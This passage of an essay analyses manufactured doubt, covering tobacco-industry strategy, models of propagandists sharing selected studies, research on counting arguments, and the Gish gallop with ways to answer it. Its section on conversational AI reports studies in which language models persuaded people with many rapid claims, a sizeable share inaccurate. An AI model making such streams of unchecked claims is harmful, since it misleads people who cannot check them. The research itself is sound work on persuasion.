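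The company wanted more than doubt, although people usually quote the memo as proof that doubt was all the industry wanted. The first objective in an accompanying document was to remove from millions of minds the "false conviction" that smoking causes lung cancer. The proposal itself says that a public controversy would create an opportunity to put across what it calls the real facts. In terms of the threshold model, the company planned to start with the factor of 3 and hoped to get the factor of 27 eventually.

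### Misleading people with real studies

An industry can create doubt without faking anything, and Weatherall and colleagues built a computer model to test how well this works. In the model, scientists compare two treatments. The old one works half the time. The new one works, say, 55% of the time, but the scientists know only that the rate is either 55% or 45%. Each scientist starts with a random degree of belief that the new treatment is better. In every round, those who favour it try it on ten patients, while those who favour the old treatment produce no new evidence. All the scientists then share results with their neighbours in a network and update their beliefs by Bayes' rule. In at least nine runs out of ten, they all end up more than 99% confident in the new treatment.

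The model also contains policy makers, who do no research and hear directly from only some of the scientists. They start out sceptical, with an average belief of 25% in the new treatment. A propagandist sees every study and passes on to the policy makers only those in which the new treatment did worse than the old one usually does. All of these studies are genuine.

Misleading studies often arise by chance. With ten patients and a true success rate of 55%, the new treatment succeeds fewer than five times in about 26% of studies, so twenty scientists produce about five misleading studies in each round. Each success multiplies the odds that the new treatment is better by 55/45, and each failure divides them by the same number, so only the difference between the number of successes and failures matters. A study with four successes and six failures therefore divides the odds by about 1.5. Three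 such studies would be enough to block action in the food additive example.

By a rough calculation from these figures, a policy maker must hear directly from at least sixteen of the twenty scientists before the evidence, on average, points the right way. An average study has 5.5 successes and 4.5 failures, a surplus of one success. An average misleading study has a surplus of three failures, and the propagandist has about five of these to share each round, for a total surplus of about sixteen failures.

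The simulations show the same pattern. Without the propagandist, policy makers' beliefs lagged slightly behind those of the scientists. With the propagandist, they often became convinced that the *old* treatment was better, though less so if they listened to more scientists. Part of the effect arose because a policy maker could hear about the same study from both a scientist and the propagandist and count it twice. When Weatherall and colleagues removed this double counting, the propagandist had less influence. By the same rough calculation, a policy maker would then need to hear from nine scientists instead of sixteen.

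Larger studies give the propagandist fewer misleading results to use. The share of studies that mislead falls to about 13% with a hundred patients per study and below 0.1% with a thousand. Adding scientists doesn't necessarily help, because if policy makers keep listening to the same number of them, a larger community mostly gives the propagandist more misleading results to choose from. A long scientific debate can also give the propagandist more of them. Earlier work by the philosopher Kevin Zollman found that scientists who take longer to agree are more likely to agree on the truth, but in this model the delay can leave the public worse off.

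In another version, the propagandist pays for new studies and publishes only the convenient ones. Small studies again work best. An industry with money for 1,000 patients could run a single study, but it would almost certainly favour the new treatment, and the industry would have to hide it. Or it could run 1,000 studies of one patient each and publish the 450 or so failures. In this version, having more independent scientists does protect policy makers. Weatherall and colleagues conclude that sharing other people's studies often serves the propagandist better, since it costs less and is harder to detect. Even a journalist who reports one study for each side in every round slows policy makers down, but doesn't turn them against the truth.

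The policy makers are naive, however, because they treat each study as a random draw. Suppose a policy maker knew that twenty scientists had each done a study and that the propagandist always passed on every unfavourable one. She would expect about ten unfavourable studies if the new treatment were worse and about five if it were better. If she received five, she should become *more* confident in the new treatment, because the count alone is about fifteen times more likely if the treatment is better than if it is worse. This is a sound argument from ignorance, based on what the propagandist didn't send, but it needs a reliable count of all the studies, which the public rarely has. Weatherall and colleagues mention that policy makers might adjust for filtered evidence, but leave that for future work.

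A campaigner who wanted to ban a harmless product could also use this method, by sharing only the studies that happened to look alarming. But the campaigner has to move the audience further, past the standard of proof, whereas the industry gains as long as policy makers haven't reached that standard, even in runs where they are slowly approaching the truth.

### What doubt costs to buy

Cheap or not, doubt has a price, and an industry has to decide how much to spend on it. Bramoullé and Orset (2015), in *Manufacturing Doubt*, model that decision. Firms pollute, and scientists think that the pollution is harmful with probability *p*. Citizens have their own belief, *q*. The government is benevolent but populist, so it sets the pollution limit that would be best if the citizens were right. Firms can pay for reports that say the pollution is harmless, and citizens mistake each report for an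 independent experiment. Each one divides the citizens' odds by a fixed factor *r*, so that after *m* reports

*q*/(1 − *q*) = [*p*/(1 − *p*)] ÷ *r*ᵐ.

The firms choose the number of reports that leaves them with the most profit after paying for them.

How much the firms campaign depends on how likely scientists think harm is. While scientists think it unlikely, the regulation is mild and the firms don't campaign. Once the scientists' probability of harm, *p*, passes a certain level, the firms buy just enough reports to hold public belief at that level, and they buy more as *p* rises. When *p* reaches a second, higher level, they stop buying reports completely.

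In one numerical example, the two levels are 30% and 97%. When scientists' belief is at 50%, the firms have to cut the odds by a factor of 2.3 to keep citizens' belief at 30%. When scientists are at 90%, the firms need a factor of 21, and just below 97% they need a factor of 75. Since every report divides the odds by the same amount, the factor of 75 takes about five times as many reports as the factor of 2.3. When the firms give up, public belief jumps from 30% to 97%, although the scientists have hardly changed their minds.

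The firms stop so suddenly because the first few reports have very little effect against a strong consensus. Halving the odds at 97% only lowers the probability to 94%, which barely affects the regulation. Firms would have to pay for these reports before reaching the ones that make a difference, and at some point the campaign costs more than it earns. Bramoullé and Orset suggest that this could explain why industries have suddenly reversed their public positions on tobacco and climate change. The percentages come from illustrative values, not industry data.

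In the model, more reliable science brings scientists to the truth faster, but it also makes each of the industry's reports more persuasive, because citizens think the reports are science too.

Governments can also have the wrong reasons for funding research. In another example, scientists begin 90% sure of harm, and firms stop campaigning when scientists are more than 87% sure. A populist government that wanted citizens to worry as little as possible would pay for four experiments. Without them, the firms would stay silent and citizens would remain 90% sure, but a few experiments might lower scientists' certainty enough to make a campaign worth the money. An independent funding agency does better, sometimes by funding so much research that firms have little room to campaign and sometimes by funding almost none. Bramoullé and Orset (2018) add in the published version, *Manufacturing doubt*,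 that under certain conditions firms campaign harder against a pollution tax than against a direct limit on pollution.

The government in Bramoullé and Orset's model has no standard of proof. It adjusts the limit a little for every change in public belief, so even a small amount of doubt benefits the firms. Real legislatures are often less flexible. In *Merchants of doubt* (Chiroleu-Assouline and Lyon, 2020), legislators face a fixed cost for making a decision, according to a summary by the Paris School of Economics. That cost works like an unwritten standard of proof. Legislators won't take up a bill unless the harm they expect it to prevent outweighs the cost, so an industry can block the bill by lowering their expectations just below that point, for example by creating a think tank that opposes the environmental groups.

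### Delay and defeat

A campaign to cast doubt has to keep up with new evidence. Suppose that every two years, research doubles the odds that a product is harmful. A campaign that cuts those odds once by a factor of 3 delays action by a little over three years. To delay it by thirty years, the campaign has to cut them by a factor of about 33,000 in total.

The tobacco companies did not manage that with the public. In 1972, Fred Panzer of the Tobacco Institute, the industry's lobbying group, reviewed almost twenty years of creating doubt in a confidential memo, reproduced in Landman (1999), *Creating Doubt About the Health Charge*. He called it a "holding strategy" that the industry had never intended as "a vehicle for victory". He wrote that it had allowed an orderly retreat in politics but had not stopped the pressure for new laws, and that public opinion had deteriorated and would keep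 getting worse. Panzer wanted to give people other explanations for smokers' illnesses, such as heredity or air pollution, because the industry was offering too few "ready-made credible alternatives". He seems to have concluded that doubt alone no longer worked on people who were free to believe whatever seemed most likely.

The industry had done better in court, where a sick smoker has the burden of proof. Panzer noted that it had not lost a single liability case. A review of *The Cigarette Papers*, a book about Brown & Williamson's documents, says that avoiding liability became the companies' main concern after the US surgeon general's 1964 report on the dangers of smoking. But Panzer added that the victories were not due to juries rejecting the case against smoking, so they are poor evidence that doubt about the science decided the cases.

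About 40% of American adults smoked in 1964 and about 20% around 2010. Medical Xpress' *Tobacco companies obstructed science, history professor says* (2007) describes the attempt to obscure the link with cancer as "long since failed". The historian Robert Proctor, whom it quotes, says the companies were by then telling courts that everyone had always known smoking was dangerous, so smokers had only themselves to blame. In 2006 a federal judge ruled that the major companies had concealed the risks for decades and ordered them to publish corrections. Appeals delayed the corrections until 2017, according to the American Lung Association's *The Gavel that Unraveled the Tobacco Industry*.

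The tobacco industry eventually lost the argument, but it kept selling cigarettes for the half century that took. It is harder to say how much of that delay its campaign caused. Weatherall and colleagues concede that change might have been slow anyway, since smoking was part of the culture, even among doctors and legislators, and the companies gave politicians a lot of money. Their model shows that selective sharing *can* mislead people who update their beliefs on whatever evidence they hear. Together with Oreskes and Conway's history, it makes a substantial effect plausible, but we can't observe what would have happened without the Tobacco Industry Research Committee.

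Some doubt that smoking causes lung cancer was reasonable at first. In the late 1950s, the statistician Ronald Fisher suggested that the same genes might make people more likely both to smoke and to get lung cancer. Fisher was a paid consultant to the tobacco industry, but his objection deserved an answer regardless, because a correlation between smoking and cancer doesn't rule out a shared genetic cause. In 1959 Jerome Cornfield and his colleagues answered that smokers had about nine times the lung cancer risk of non-smokers, so a hidden cause that explained the whole difference would have to be at least nine times as common among smokers. Nobody had found such a cause, so answering Fisher's objection produced a better argument that smoking causes lung cancer.

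Accusing opponents of manufacturing doubt can also be a way to avoid answering them. Schachtman Law's *Manufacturing Consent*, a combative and partisan post on a legal blog, complains that campaigning scientists use the phrase to dismiss opposing views without addressing their substance. Even so, a bad motive doesn't make an objection unsound. The tobacco industry's committee supported Wilhelm Hueper, whose work the industry liked because it drew attention to causes of lung cancer other than smoking. His research nonetheless showed convincingly that asbestos is one of those causes.

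*The Fight Against Doubt* (2018) recommends making scientists more trustworthy and being more realistic about how far science can settle policy. Scientists may be able to say that a chemical has an 80% chance of being harmful, but whether that is enough to act on depends on how bad it would be to restrict a harmless chemical or allow a harmful one. Bramoullé and Orset cite a 2013 review by the European Environment Agency, which found far more cases of governments ignoring early warnings that later research confirmed than of governments taking needless precautions. The comparison may be somewhat unfair, because once a government has banned something, people have less reason to find out whether it was harmless. If it is even roughly right, regulators have been demanding too much proof of harm, which has let objectors stop them by raising too little doubt.

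## Does a larger number of arguments persuade people who are not thinking hard?

The policy makers in Weatherall and colleagues' model were naive about where their studies came from, but they did weigh each one. Many real audiences may instead go by who made more points, like the members of the club choosing a treasurer. Since around 1980, psychologists have been testing whether people judge arguments this way, with mixed results.

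### Weighing arguments or counting them

The best-known explanation is in *The Elaboration Likelihood Model of Persuasion* (1986), by the psychologists Richard Petty and John Cacioppo. They use "elaboration" to mean how carefully a person thinks about the information relevant to an issue, which is a matter of degree. If a treasury secretary proposes a tax reform, one citizen might go to the library, consult tax attorneys and recalculate her own taxes under the new rules, while another might support the reform simply because she trusts the secretary.

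How much people elaborate depends on their motivation and their ability. They think harder about a proposal that will affect them, and less thoroughly when they are distracted, know little about the subject or can't follow the message. The less they elaborate, the more they rely on cues, which are simple signs that a message is probably right, such as the speaker's expertise or the number of arguments. So people who lack the ability to evaluate arguments may count them instead, even when they badly want to get the answer right, as a conscientious juror might when choosing between two statisticians.

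Counting arguments is often a sensible shortcut. *Access to attitude relevant information in memory as a determinant of persuasion* (Wood, Kallgren and Priesler, 1985) discusses why people might learn the rule that length implies strength. Someone with nine reasons for moving house has probably thought about it more than someone with one. Judging the quality of the reasons takes more effort because you have to examine each one. The shortcut stops working when speakers know the audience is using it and add reasons just to raise the count.

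An earlier experiment found the same split with a different cue. Petty, Cacioppo and Goldman (1981), in *Personal Involvement as a Determinant of Argument-Based Persuasion*, gave students a message arguing for a proposal they were inclined to disagree with. Argument strength mattered most to students who thought the proposal would affect them, while the others responded more to the source's expertise.

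### Three arguments or nine

Petty and Cacioppo tested how the number of arguments affects persuasion in an experiment published in 1984. They asked 168 students to read a message in favour of requiring everyone at their university to pass an exam before graduating. Some students read that the requirement would start the following year, which gave them a reason to care. Others read that it would start in ten years, long after they had left. The message contained either three or nine arguments, which were either all strong or all weak. There were eight combinations, with about 21 students in each.

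The researchers had chosen the arguments in a preliminary study, making sure the weak ones were about as easy to understand as the strong ones. After reading the message, the students rated the proposed exam on four nine-point scales, from good to bad, beneficial to harmful, wise to foolish and favourable to unfavourable. They then listed the thoughts they'd had.

A Japanese summary of the experiment, *petty cacioppo 特集論拠の質と数は区別しよう* (2016), gives the direction of the results. Among students whom the exam would not affect, nine arguments persuaded more than three, and it made no difference whether the arguments were strong or weak. Among students who might have to sit the exam, nine arguments persuaded more than three when the arguments were strong, but less when they were weak.

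Invented numbers can show how this could happen. Suppose a student who isn't thinking hard gives every argument one point in favour of the exam, whatever its quality. Three arguments then score 3 and nine score 9. A student who is thinking hard gives each strong argument +2. She gives each weak one −1, because it makes her think of what is wrong with it and suspect that the proposal has no better support. Going from three strong arguments to nine raises her total from 6 to 18, while going from three weak ones to nine lowers it from −3 to −9.

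Researchers in this tradition call an argument weak if people who think about it in a pretest have mostly unfavourable thoughts. *A Normative And Empirical Approach To Petty And Cacioppo’s ‘Strong’ And ‘Weak’* (2002), a conference paper on argumentation, objects that this comes close to making the theory true by definition, because the arguments called strong are the ones that thoughtful people already find convincing.

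By this definition, a strong argument also doesn't have to be true. An invented statistic can qualify if readers can't tell that it was made up. The 1984 result therefore suggests that careful thought protects people against a long list of weak reasons, but it doesn't show that the same is true for a long list of plausible falsehoods, which require knowledge to detect.

### How far to trust the result

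Other experiments from the same period don't clearly fit the idea that people who aren't thinking hard are persuaded by the number of arguments. In *Heuristic Versus Systematic Information Processing and the Use of Source Versus Message*, Chaiken (1980) gave people a message with either two or six arguments, from a likable or an unlikable communicator. Six arguments changed opinions more than two did among readers who expected to discuss the topic at a later session. Readers who expected to discuss something else had less reason to think hard about the message, but the number of arguments made no difference to them, and they relied on how likable the communicator was.

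That may be because they already had a cue. A reader who can go by whether she likes the speaker doesn't need to notice how long the list is, and six arguments may not look like many anyway. But if so, the number of arguments is only one of several cues an inattentive person might notice, and we can't predict from the theory alone which one it will be.

*Relationship between Involvement in an Issue and Number of Arguments* (1987) again compared three arguments with nine. To make sure that the involved students really were involved, the study let them vote on the questions in their own final examination. The arguments were of moderate quality. Neither involvement nor the number of arguments had a significant main effect on anything the study measured. The model roughly predicts this for involved students, since mediocre arguments should neither help nor hurt much. But uninvolved students should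 still have been persuaded more by nine arguments than by three.

Other results behind the model have also been disputed. A 1983 experiment reported that argument quality makes more difference to people with a high "need for cognition", meaning people who enjoy thinking. Many Labs 3, in which university laboratories repeated earlier psychology experiments, included this one, and 2,365 people took part in the laboratory versions. FORRT's *Effects of need for cognition on message evaluation, recall, and persuasion* records that these participants found strong arguments more convincing than weak ones, but that those who enjoyed thinking did not reliably show a bigger difference than the rest.

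Petty and Cacioppo replied that the project's version of the experiment had limitations. Luttrell, Petty and Xu tested some of these in 2017 and found the original pattern again with a revised procedure. *Observe, Hypothesize, Test, Repeat* reports an attempt to repeat the 2017 study in nine places with 1,219 people. The pattern appeared under the revised procedure, but it was much smaller than in the 2017 study and accounted for about 2% of the variation in people's attitudes.

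So the difference between people who enjoy thinking and people who don't is probably real but small. The dispute is about argument quality, and none of these replications tested whether nine arguments persuade more than three, so they are little help in judging lists of arguments. They do give some reason for caution about the 1984 experiment, which came from the same research programme and had only about 21 students per condition. An effect that depends on a combination of involvement, number and quality is hard to measure with groups that small.

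### When more arguments persuade less

Speakers usually have a few strong arguments and have to decide whether to add some weak ones; they rarely choose between nine strong arguments and nine weak ones. Friedrich and colleagues (1996), in *Argument Integration and Attitude-Change*, tested this with another message about final-year exams, varying the numbers of strong and weak arguments and the readers' involvement. As they had predicted for involved readers, adding weak arguments made the strong ones less persuasive. Friedrich and Smith (1998), in *Suppressive Influence of Weak Arguments in Mixed-Quality Messages*, followed up with two studies of why this happens.

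The earlier calculation shows one way a larger number of arguments could persuade people who are not thinking hard. Adding six weak arguments to three strong ones raises the score from 3 to 9 for the student who only counts arguments. The careful student scores each weak argument at −1, so her total falls from 6 to 0.

Weak arguments could make a case less persuasive even if each one counted slightly in the speaker's favour. Suppose a reader judges a case by the average quality of its arguments, and the speaker has three strong arguments worth +2 each. Adding six arguments worth +0.5 each raises the total from 6 to 9 but lowers the average from 2 to 1. Other readers judge a case only by its best argument, so adding weaker ones does not affect them. In the 1996 study, the thoughts readers listed suggested that they were weighing unfavourable thoughts about the weak arguments against favourable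 thoughts about the strong ones.

This matters for objectors too. Wilma's question about arsenic is a good one. If she adds that scientists have been wrong before and that the test tube looks a bit cloudy, a chemist in the audience may wonder whether her first question was a lucky guess, but most other listeners will just hear three problems with Bruce's claim.

The marketing researchers Suzanne Shu and Kurt Carlson argued in 2014 that advertisers should stop at three claims. According to Priceonomics, they had students read product descriptions with varying numbers of claims and rate how convinced they were from 1 to 7. One cereal, for example, was "healthier, better tasting, crunchier, sweeter, organic, and with higher quality ingredients". The text came either from the packet or from a more objective source, such as a consumer magazine. Wharton@Work's summary of the research, *For Effective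 Persuasion, Turn the Focus off of Yourself* (2014), reports that three reasons got people's attention and further ones made them sceptical. *When the “Charm of Three” Fades* (2021) found the same pattern, though it depended on whether people were forming mental images of the product.

According to CBIA's *In Marketing Three's a Charm*, the limit of three doesn't apply when people think the source isn't trying to persuade them, or when they lack the spare mental capacity to notice that the seller is trying too hard. Someone who is half listening may never get suspicious, so suspicion is another defence that mostly protects people who are already paying attention.

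A long list of arguments probably makes a speaker seem both more expert and more intent on persuading. Bergman, Hussein, Catapano and Tormala (2025), cited in Rinaldo's *How Every Extra Argument Raises Your Expertise and Their Guard*, report both effects. Whether the list helps depends on which impression is stronger. A speaker whom the audience expects to be neutral, such as a scientist giving evidence, should be able to use a longer list than a salesman.

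### Claims in conversations with AI

In the last two years, much larger experiments, involving far more than three claims, have found that conversations with more factual claims tend to be more persuasive. Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025), in *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, had 19 language models argue with almost 77,000 British adults about political issues. People rated their agreement with a statement on a 100-point scale before and after the conversation.

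The researchers told each model to use one of eight strategies, chosen at random, or simply to be as persuasive as it could. Providing facts and evidence worked best. It moved opinions by 10.6 points, compared with 8.3 for the plain instruction, and beat telling stories and appealing to people's moral values. Strategies that produced more checkable claims persuaded more, by about 0.3 points per extra claim. With so few strategies, the correlation of 0.76 is very uncertain (its plausible range is 0.05 to 0.99). But models trained to be more persuasive also tended to make more claims, and overall the number of claims explained 44% of the differences in persuasiveness between conditions.

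The extra claims were often less accurate. For one version of GPT-4o, 62% of claims were accurate when it was told to provide information, compared with 78% otherwise. In the most persuasive conditions, the models made about 22 claims per conversation, and 30% of them, or six or seven, were inaccurate. The average conversation had five or six claims, and 16% of them, or about one, were inaccurate. At Hassan and colleagues' rate of a day per claim, a professional would need a working month to check 22 claims, while the conversations lasted nine minutes on average. Hackenburg and colleagues used a language model to check more than 466,000 claims.

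The false claims don't seem to have caused the persuasion. Once the researchers accounted for the total number of claims, conversations with more inaccurate claims were no more persuasive. They also told one model to make things up, and it persuaded people no better. This second test is weak because the instruction raised the share of inaccurate claims by only 2.5 percentage points. Still, a false claim seems to persuade about as well as a true one. If so, lying helps a persuader only when false claims are quicker to come up with than true ones. That is usually the case for people, who can invent a statistic faster than they can look one up, but a language model can write either kind of claim in a second.

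In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) compared AI with human persuaders. The strongest humans were 56 competitive debaters, four of them world champions, who chose the issues and had about eight hours of paid preparation. AI moved opinions further than they did. The researchers then gave 43 of the debaters a coaching tool that let them practise against the AI and see what it would have written at any point in their old conversations. AI still out-persuaded these debaters by 4.1 points.

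The AI had been writing almost 300 words per message and replying in under a second, while the debaters wrote 54 words and took a minute and a half. So the researchers tested the AI at human speed, with messages about as long as the debaters'. Its advantage over the coached debaters disappeared. Under these limits, it made about 12 checkable claims per conversation, down from about 37. People also rated its arguments as weaker and said they had learned less, and both ratings fell by almost twice as much as their enjoyment of the conversation.

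Across 13 groups of human and AI persuaders, the average number of claims accounted for 89% of the differences in how much they changed people's minds. The average number of accurate claims accounted for 75%. The number of claims also predicted persuasion better than the number of words did, so the AI's advantage didn't come just from writing more.

But the number of claims can't be the only thing that matters. After coaching, the debaters made between four and five claims per conversation, about 1.6 (54%) more than before, yet they tied with a slowed-down AI that made about twelve. Each of their claims must have been more persuasive, or they must have done something else well. Slowing the AI changed its speed, message length and number of claims all at once, so we can't tell from the experiment how much of the lost advantage was due to the number of claims.

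### Were these people thinking?

Hackenburg and colleagues suggest several possible explanations for these results, which their data can't separate. People may have counted the AI's claims without making the effort to weigh them, as in the 1984 experiment. Each claim might instead add a little persuasion of its own, or a longer list might be more likely to include the one argument that suits a particular person. A checkable claim also isn't the same as an argument, since one argument may need several facts to support it.

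The people in the 2026 experiments don't seem to have been very inattentive. Their conversations typically lasted 14 minutes, and they had to write replies. Petty and Cacioppo's theory also predicts that opinions based on cues fade faster than opinions based on careful thought. When Hackenburg and colleagues contacted people again five to ten months later, the AI's effect had shrunk from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect from 7.3 to 0.4, which the researchers couldn't distinguish from zero. The AI's effect lasted at least as well as that of the human persuaders, who wrote slowly and made far fewer claims. This is hard to explain if participants were only counting arguments.

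People may have lacked the ability to evaluate what they were told. They could barely tell when their partner was saying false things. The share of inaccurate claims correlated at just 0.05 with their feeling that the partner had lied or made things up, and they felt they had learned as much from inaccurate claims as from accurate ones. The AI's advantage over human persuaders was also somewhat larger among people who knew less about the issue. Long, rapid messages may have left everyone less time to think of replies.

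This makes the danger wider than the 1980s experiments suggested. An audience can listen closely, find each of thirty claims reasonable, and be right to change its mind given what it has heard, even though ten of the claims are false. Asking people to concentrate harder wouldn't help much, because they would also need to know something about the subject or have someone tell them which claims were wrong.

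The limit of three claims doesn't seem to have applied to these conversations, perhaps because the AI was giving evidence for a single conclusion, whereas a cereal packet lists six virtues without evidence for any of them. The AI also spread its claims over several messages, often in reply to something the person had said.

### Who gains from a longer list

These findings are not specific to objectors. Most of the evidence comes from messages that argued for something. The 1984 message proposed an exam, the cereal packet promoted the cereal, and the AI systems argued for particular policy positions. The Rotman School of Management describes one experiment that included both sides. Participants imagined they were jurors and read one, four or seven arguments from the prosecution and from the defence. The more arguments the prosecution gave, the guiltier participants thought the defendant was,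 and extra arguments helped the defence in the same way.

An objector gains more than a proponent only if objections are quicker to make. Suppose each side has five minutes. The proponent spends 50 seconds on each claim and its evidence, and the objector spends 10 seconds on each doubt, so she makes six points and he makes thirty. But if the audience only counts points, she can leave out her evidence without losing anything and make thirty points too. The objector stays ahead only if something stops her from doing this. She might be too honest to assert what she can't support, though an honest objector would have the same problem. Or the rules or the listeners might require evidence for claims but not for doubts.

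Both objectors and proponents also gain when their points go unanswered. Nobody argued the other side in Hackenburg and colleagues' conversations, which makes them more like consultancy than debate. Only the listener could challenge the AI's 37 claims. An opponent with time to answer five of them would have left 32 unanswered, which is why the Gish gallop works best when time is limited and why researchers have tested whether AI debaters can persuade judges by being wordier.

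## How does a Gish gallop work, and how can it be answered?

A Gish gallop is the tactic of making more weak or false claims than an opponent has time to answer. The anthropologist Eugenie Scott coined the name while running the National Center for Science Education (NCSE), an American organisation that defends the teaching of evolution. She named the tactic after Duane Gish, a biochemist at the Institute for Creation Research who had debated "far over 300 times" by 1994, according to *Debating the ICR's Duane Gish* (Trott, 1994). Scott had been getting more and more calls about debates between creationists and scientists, and in *Debates and the Globetrotters* (Scott, 1994) she urged scientists to think hard before agreeing to take part.

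In most of these debates, the creationist spoke for 45 minutes or an hour while the scientist had to keep quiet. In Scott's example, a creationist could claim in a single sentence that the palaeontologist Stephen Jay Gould, a famous evolutionist, has admitted that the fossil record doesn't support gradual evolution. The scientist then has to explain that Gould was arguing about how fast species evolve, that he never doubted that they do, and that a famous name wouldn't settle the question anyway.

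Even a scientist who answers several points well runs into what Scott calls the "Yeah, but..." syndrome. Listeners accept that the creationist was wrong about radiometric dating, but want to know why the scientist didn't mention polonium halos. These are tiny discoloured rings in rock that some creationists cite as evidence that granite formed instantly.

Scott was writing from experience and had no measurements of how many minds Gish changed. Most of the audience already supported the creationist, and some arrived by church bus, so the people who congratulated him afterwards may have agreed with him before the debate. Her title compares the creationists to the Harlem Globetrotters, an exhibition basketball team whose opponents sometimes scored without anybody noticing.

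### Forty-five claims in fifteen minutes

Suppose a galloper has 15 minutes and makes 45 claims at 20 seconds each. His opponent also has 15 minutes and needs 90 seconds to answer each claim, so she answers ten and leaves 35 unanswered. These numbers are illustrative, and 90 seconds would be a quick answer to the Gould quotation.

Giving both speakers more time doesn't increase the share of his claims she can answer. With an hour each, he makes 180 claims and she answers 40. When their time is equal, that share is the time it takes to make a claim divided by the time it takes to answer one, here 20/90, or about 22%. To answer all 45 of his original claims, she would need 67.5 minutes to his 15.

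Scott recommended a different format, in which each round covers one agreed topic, such as intermediate fossils. The creationist gets ten minutes, the scientist gets five to reply, and the creationist gets two more. They then swap roles for the next topic. The narrow topic makes up for the unequal time, which by the arithmetic above is enough for 30 claims but only three answers. It is hard to find 30 different things to say about intermediate fossils, one explanation of how rarely fossils form may answer several of them, and the scientist knows what to prepare. Scott reports that the Institute for Creation Research refused this format whenever anyone proposed it.

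### What the tactic needs

A galloper depends on a fixed clock, on an audience that counts unanswered points as conceded, and on paying no penalty for false claims.

A Gish gallop can work even when there is no time limit on replies. *Gish gallop* (2024), a history of the phrase, records that in 2010 the physicist Greg Gbur applied Scott's term to a web page listing 24 supposed counterexamples to relativity. Anyone could take as long as they needed to answer that page, but few readers would spend an evening on the answers.

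Listeners who count unanswered points as conceded are making an understandable mistake. Even an opponent who could refute all 45 claims would leave 35 unanswered, so the audience can learn almost nothing from her silence on those.

The mistake can matter even if each unanswered point has only a slight effect. Suppose a listener starts 95% confident in evolution, which is odds of 19 to 1, and each of the 35 unanswered points lowers those odds by 5%. Together they divide the odds by about six, which leaves the listener 76% confident. That may be enough for a galloper who only wants the school board to think the question is still open.

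Suppose the galloper gains one point with the audience for each unanswered claim and loses *k* points for each refuted one. With 35 claims unanswered and 10 refuted, he ends up with 35 − 10*k* points, so he comes out ahead if *k* is less than 3.5. *k* is probably close to zero before a friendly crowd, but it can be very high in court, because a jury that catches a witness in one lie may stop believing the rest of the testimony.

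As with Brandolini's law, the advantage goes to careless speakers, whether they are casting doubt or making claims. Gish was mainly an objector who spent much of his time attacking evolution. But by 2012 an American newspaper columnist had applied the term to Mitt Romney's presidential campaign, and a Scientific American article (2024) applied it to Donald Trump's debate with Joe Biden that June. Candidates make claims about their own records and plans as well as attacking those of their opponents.

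### Spreading and dropped arguments

American policy debate, a competitive format in which one school or university team proposes a policy and another opposes it, has an openly accepted version of the same tactic. By convention, judges treat an argument as conceded if the other team "drops" it, meaning never answers it. Debaters therefore talk as fast as they can, a practice called "spreading", from "speed" and "reading". It dominated the American school circuit in the 1990s.

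In the usual high-school version, the opposing team gives two speeches in a row, of eight and five minutes, and the proposing team then has five minutes to reply. If the opposing team makes a new argument every 20 seconds, it makes 39 of them, which leaves the proposing team less than eight seconds to answer each one. In exchange, the proposing team gives both the first and the last speech of the round.

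The convention gives the attacking side a reason to add arguments it doesn't expect to win. The other team may lose the round if they miss an argument that took 20 seconds to make, and a false argument that they drop counts as much as a true one. The attackers can also wait to see which arguments the other team answers badly and spend their last speech on those.

The answering side has a reason to respond to every claim, even briefly, because the judge may treat an unanswered one as conceded. A full refutation takes 90 seconds, but saying "they have no evidence for that" takes three. At ten seconds each, a speaker could respond to all 45 of the galloper's claims in seven and a half minutes. This removes most of the time advantage, but it makes the answers about as shallow as the claims.

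Skilled debaters also have better options. They can concede a point that doesn't affect the result. For example, a team can admit that a policy would cost $10 million and still argue that it is a good idea. They can also "turn" an argument. If the opposing team says that the policy would raise fuel prices and the proposing team shows that it would lower them, the point now counts in favour of the policy, even if the opposing team abandons it. Weak arguments therefore carry some risk in policy debate. Gish ran less risk because listeners seldom keep track of which arguments a speaker has quietly dropped.

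A trained judge also writes down every argument, and both teams know the convention and can speak equally fast. A biologist who debated Gish after preparing a lecture on natural selection had none of these protections.

Defenders of spreading say that speed allows deeper debates than a slow style aimed at persuading untrained judges. Senator Ted Cruz, a champion debater as a student, called spreading "a pernicious disease". Organisers introduced the slower public forum format in the early 2000s, and another format, started in 2016, requires a conversational speaking speed. Slower speech leaves opponents fewer claims to answer, though it doesn't stop anyone from making false ones.

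### Ways of answering

The galloper's opponent could answer many claims at once if they share a mistake. If his 45 claims rest on five mistakes, she can spend three minutes on each mistake and finish on time. The psychologists Philipp Schmid and Cornelia Betsch use a scheme that sorts the arguments against vaccines into five topics, such as safety and trust, and five techniques, such as citing fake experts or picking out convenient data. A speaker who prepares an answer for each topic, or one for each technique, is ready for most of what she will hear. But two claims about fossils may contain different mistakes, and if she answers them together, the galloper can fairly say that she skipped one.

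The journalist Mehdi Hasan recommends picking the most ludicrous claim, staying on it until you have thoroughly refuted it, and telling the audience that the speaker is using a Gish gallop. This could work by raising the penalty *k*, because listeners who have seen one claim refuted may stop trusting the others. But the responder chose that claim because it was the weakest, so its failure is poor evidence about the other 44. A listener who notices this can still object that those claims haven't been answered.

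Interrupting prevents a backlog of unanswered claims. If she answers each claim as soon as he makes it, each claim and its answer take 110 seconds, so they get through 16 claims in half an hour. Scott refused formal debates but often appeared on radio and television with creationists, because there she could stop Gish and ask what else we should expect to see if his claim were true. Interrupting only works if the host allows it, and a galloper can interrupt too.

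Answering quickly also makes mistakes more likely. If she says "40" when the right figure is 43, her opponent may use the slip to suggest that she is careless about everything. The neurologist Steven Novella calls this "weaponized pedantry".

A speaker who knows which claims are coming can answer them in advance. Trott describes Gish's presentation as formulaic, so an opponent could have prepared for it. Research on climate misinformation suggests that advance answers should explain the misleading technique as well as the facts. According to *A technocognitive approach to detecting fallacies in climate misinformation*, corrections that explained the technique worked equally well before and after the misinformation, while purely factual corrections failed if the misinformation came afterwards. Answering in advance doesn't shorten the answers, though, so if she uses her 15 minutes on the ten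 claims she expects, he can still make the other 35.

Scott advised anyone who insisted on debating to attack the creationist's account instead of defending evolution, for instance by asking how a single flood could have laid down the geological record, or how all living creatures could descend from the few aboard Noah's Ark. The scientist then asks the 20-second questions, and the creationist needs 90 seconds to answer each. Her advice suggests that objecting has an advantage in a timed debate, and that honest people can use it too. But a scientist who wins this way has only shown that creationism has serious problems, and listeners may not learn why biologists accept evolution.

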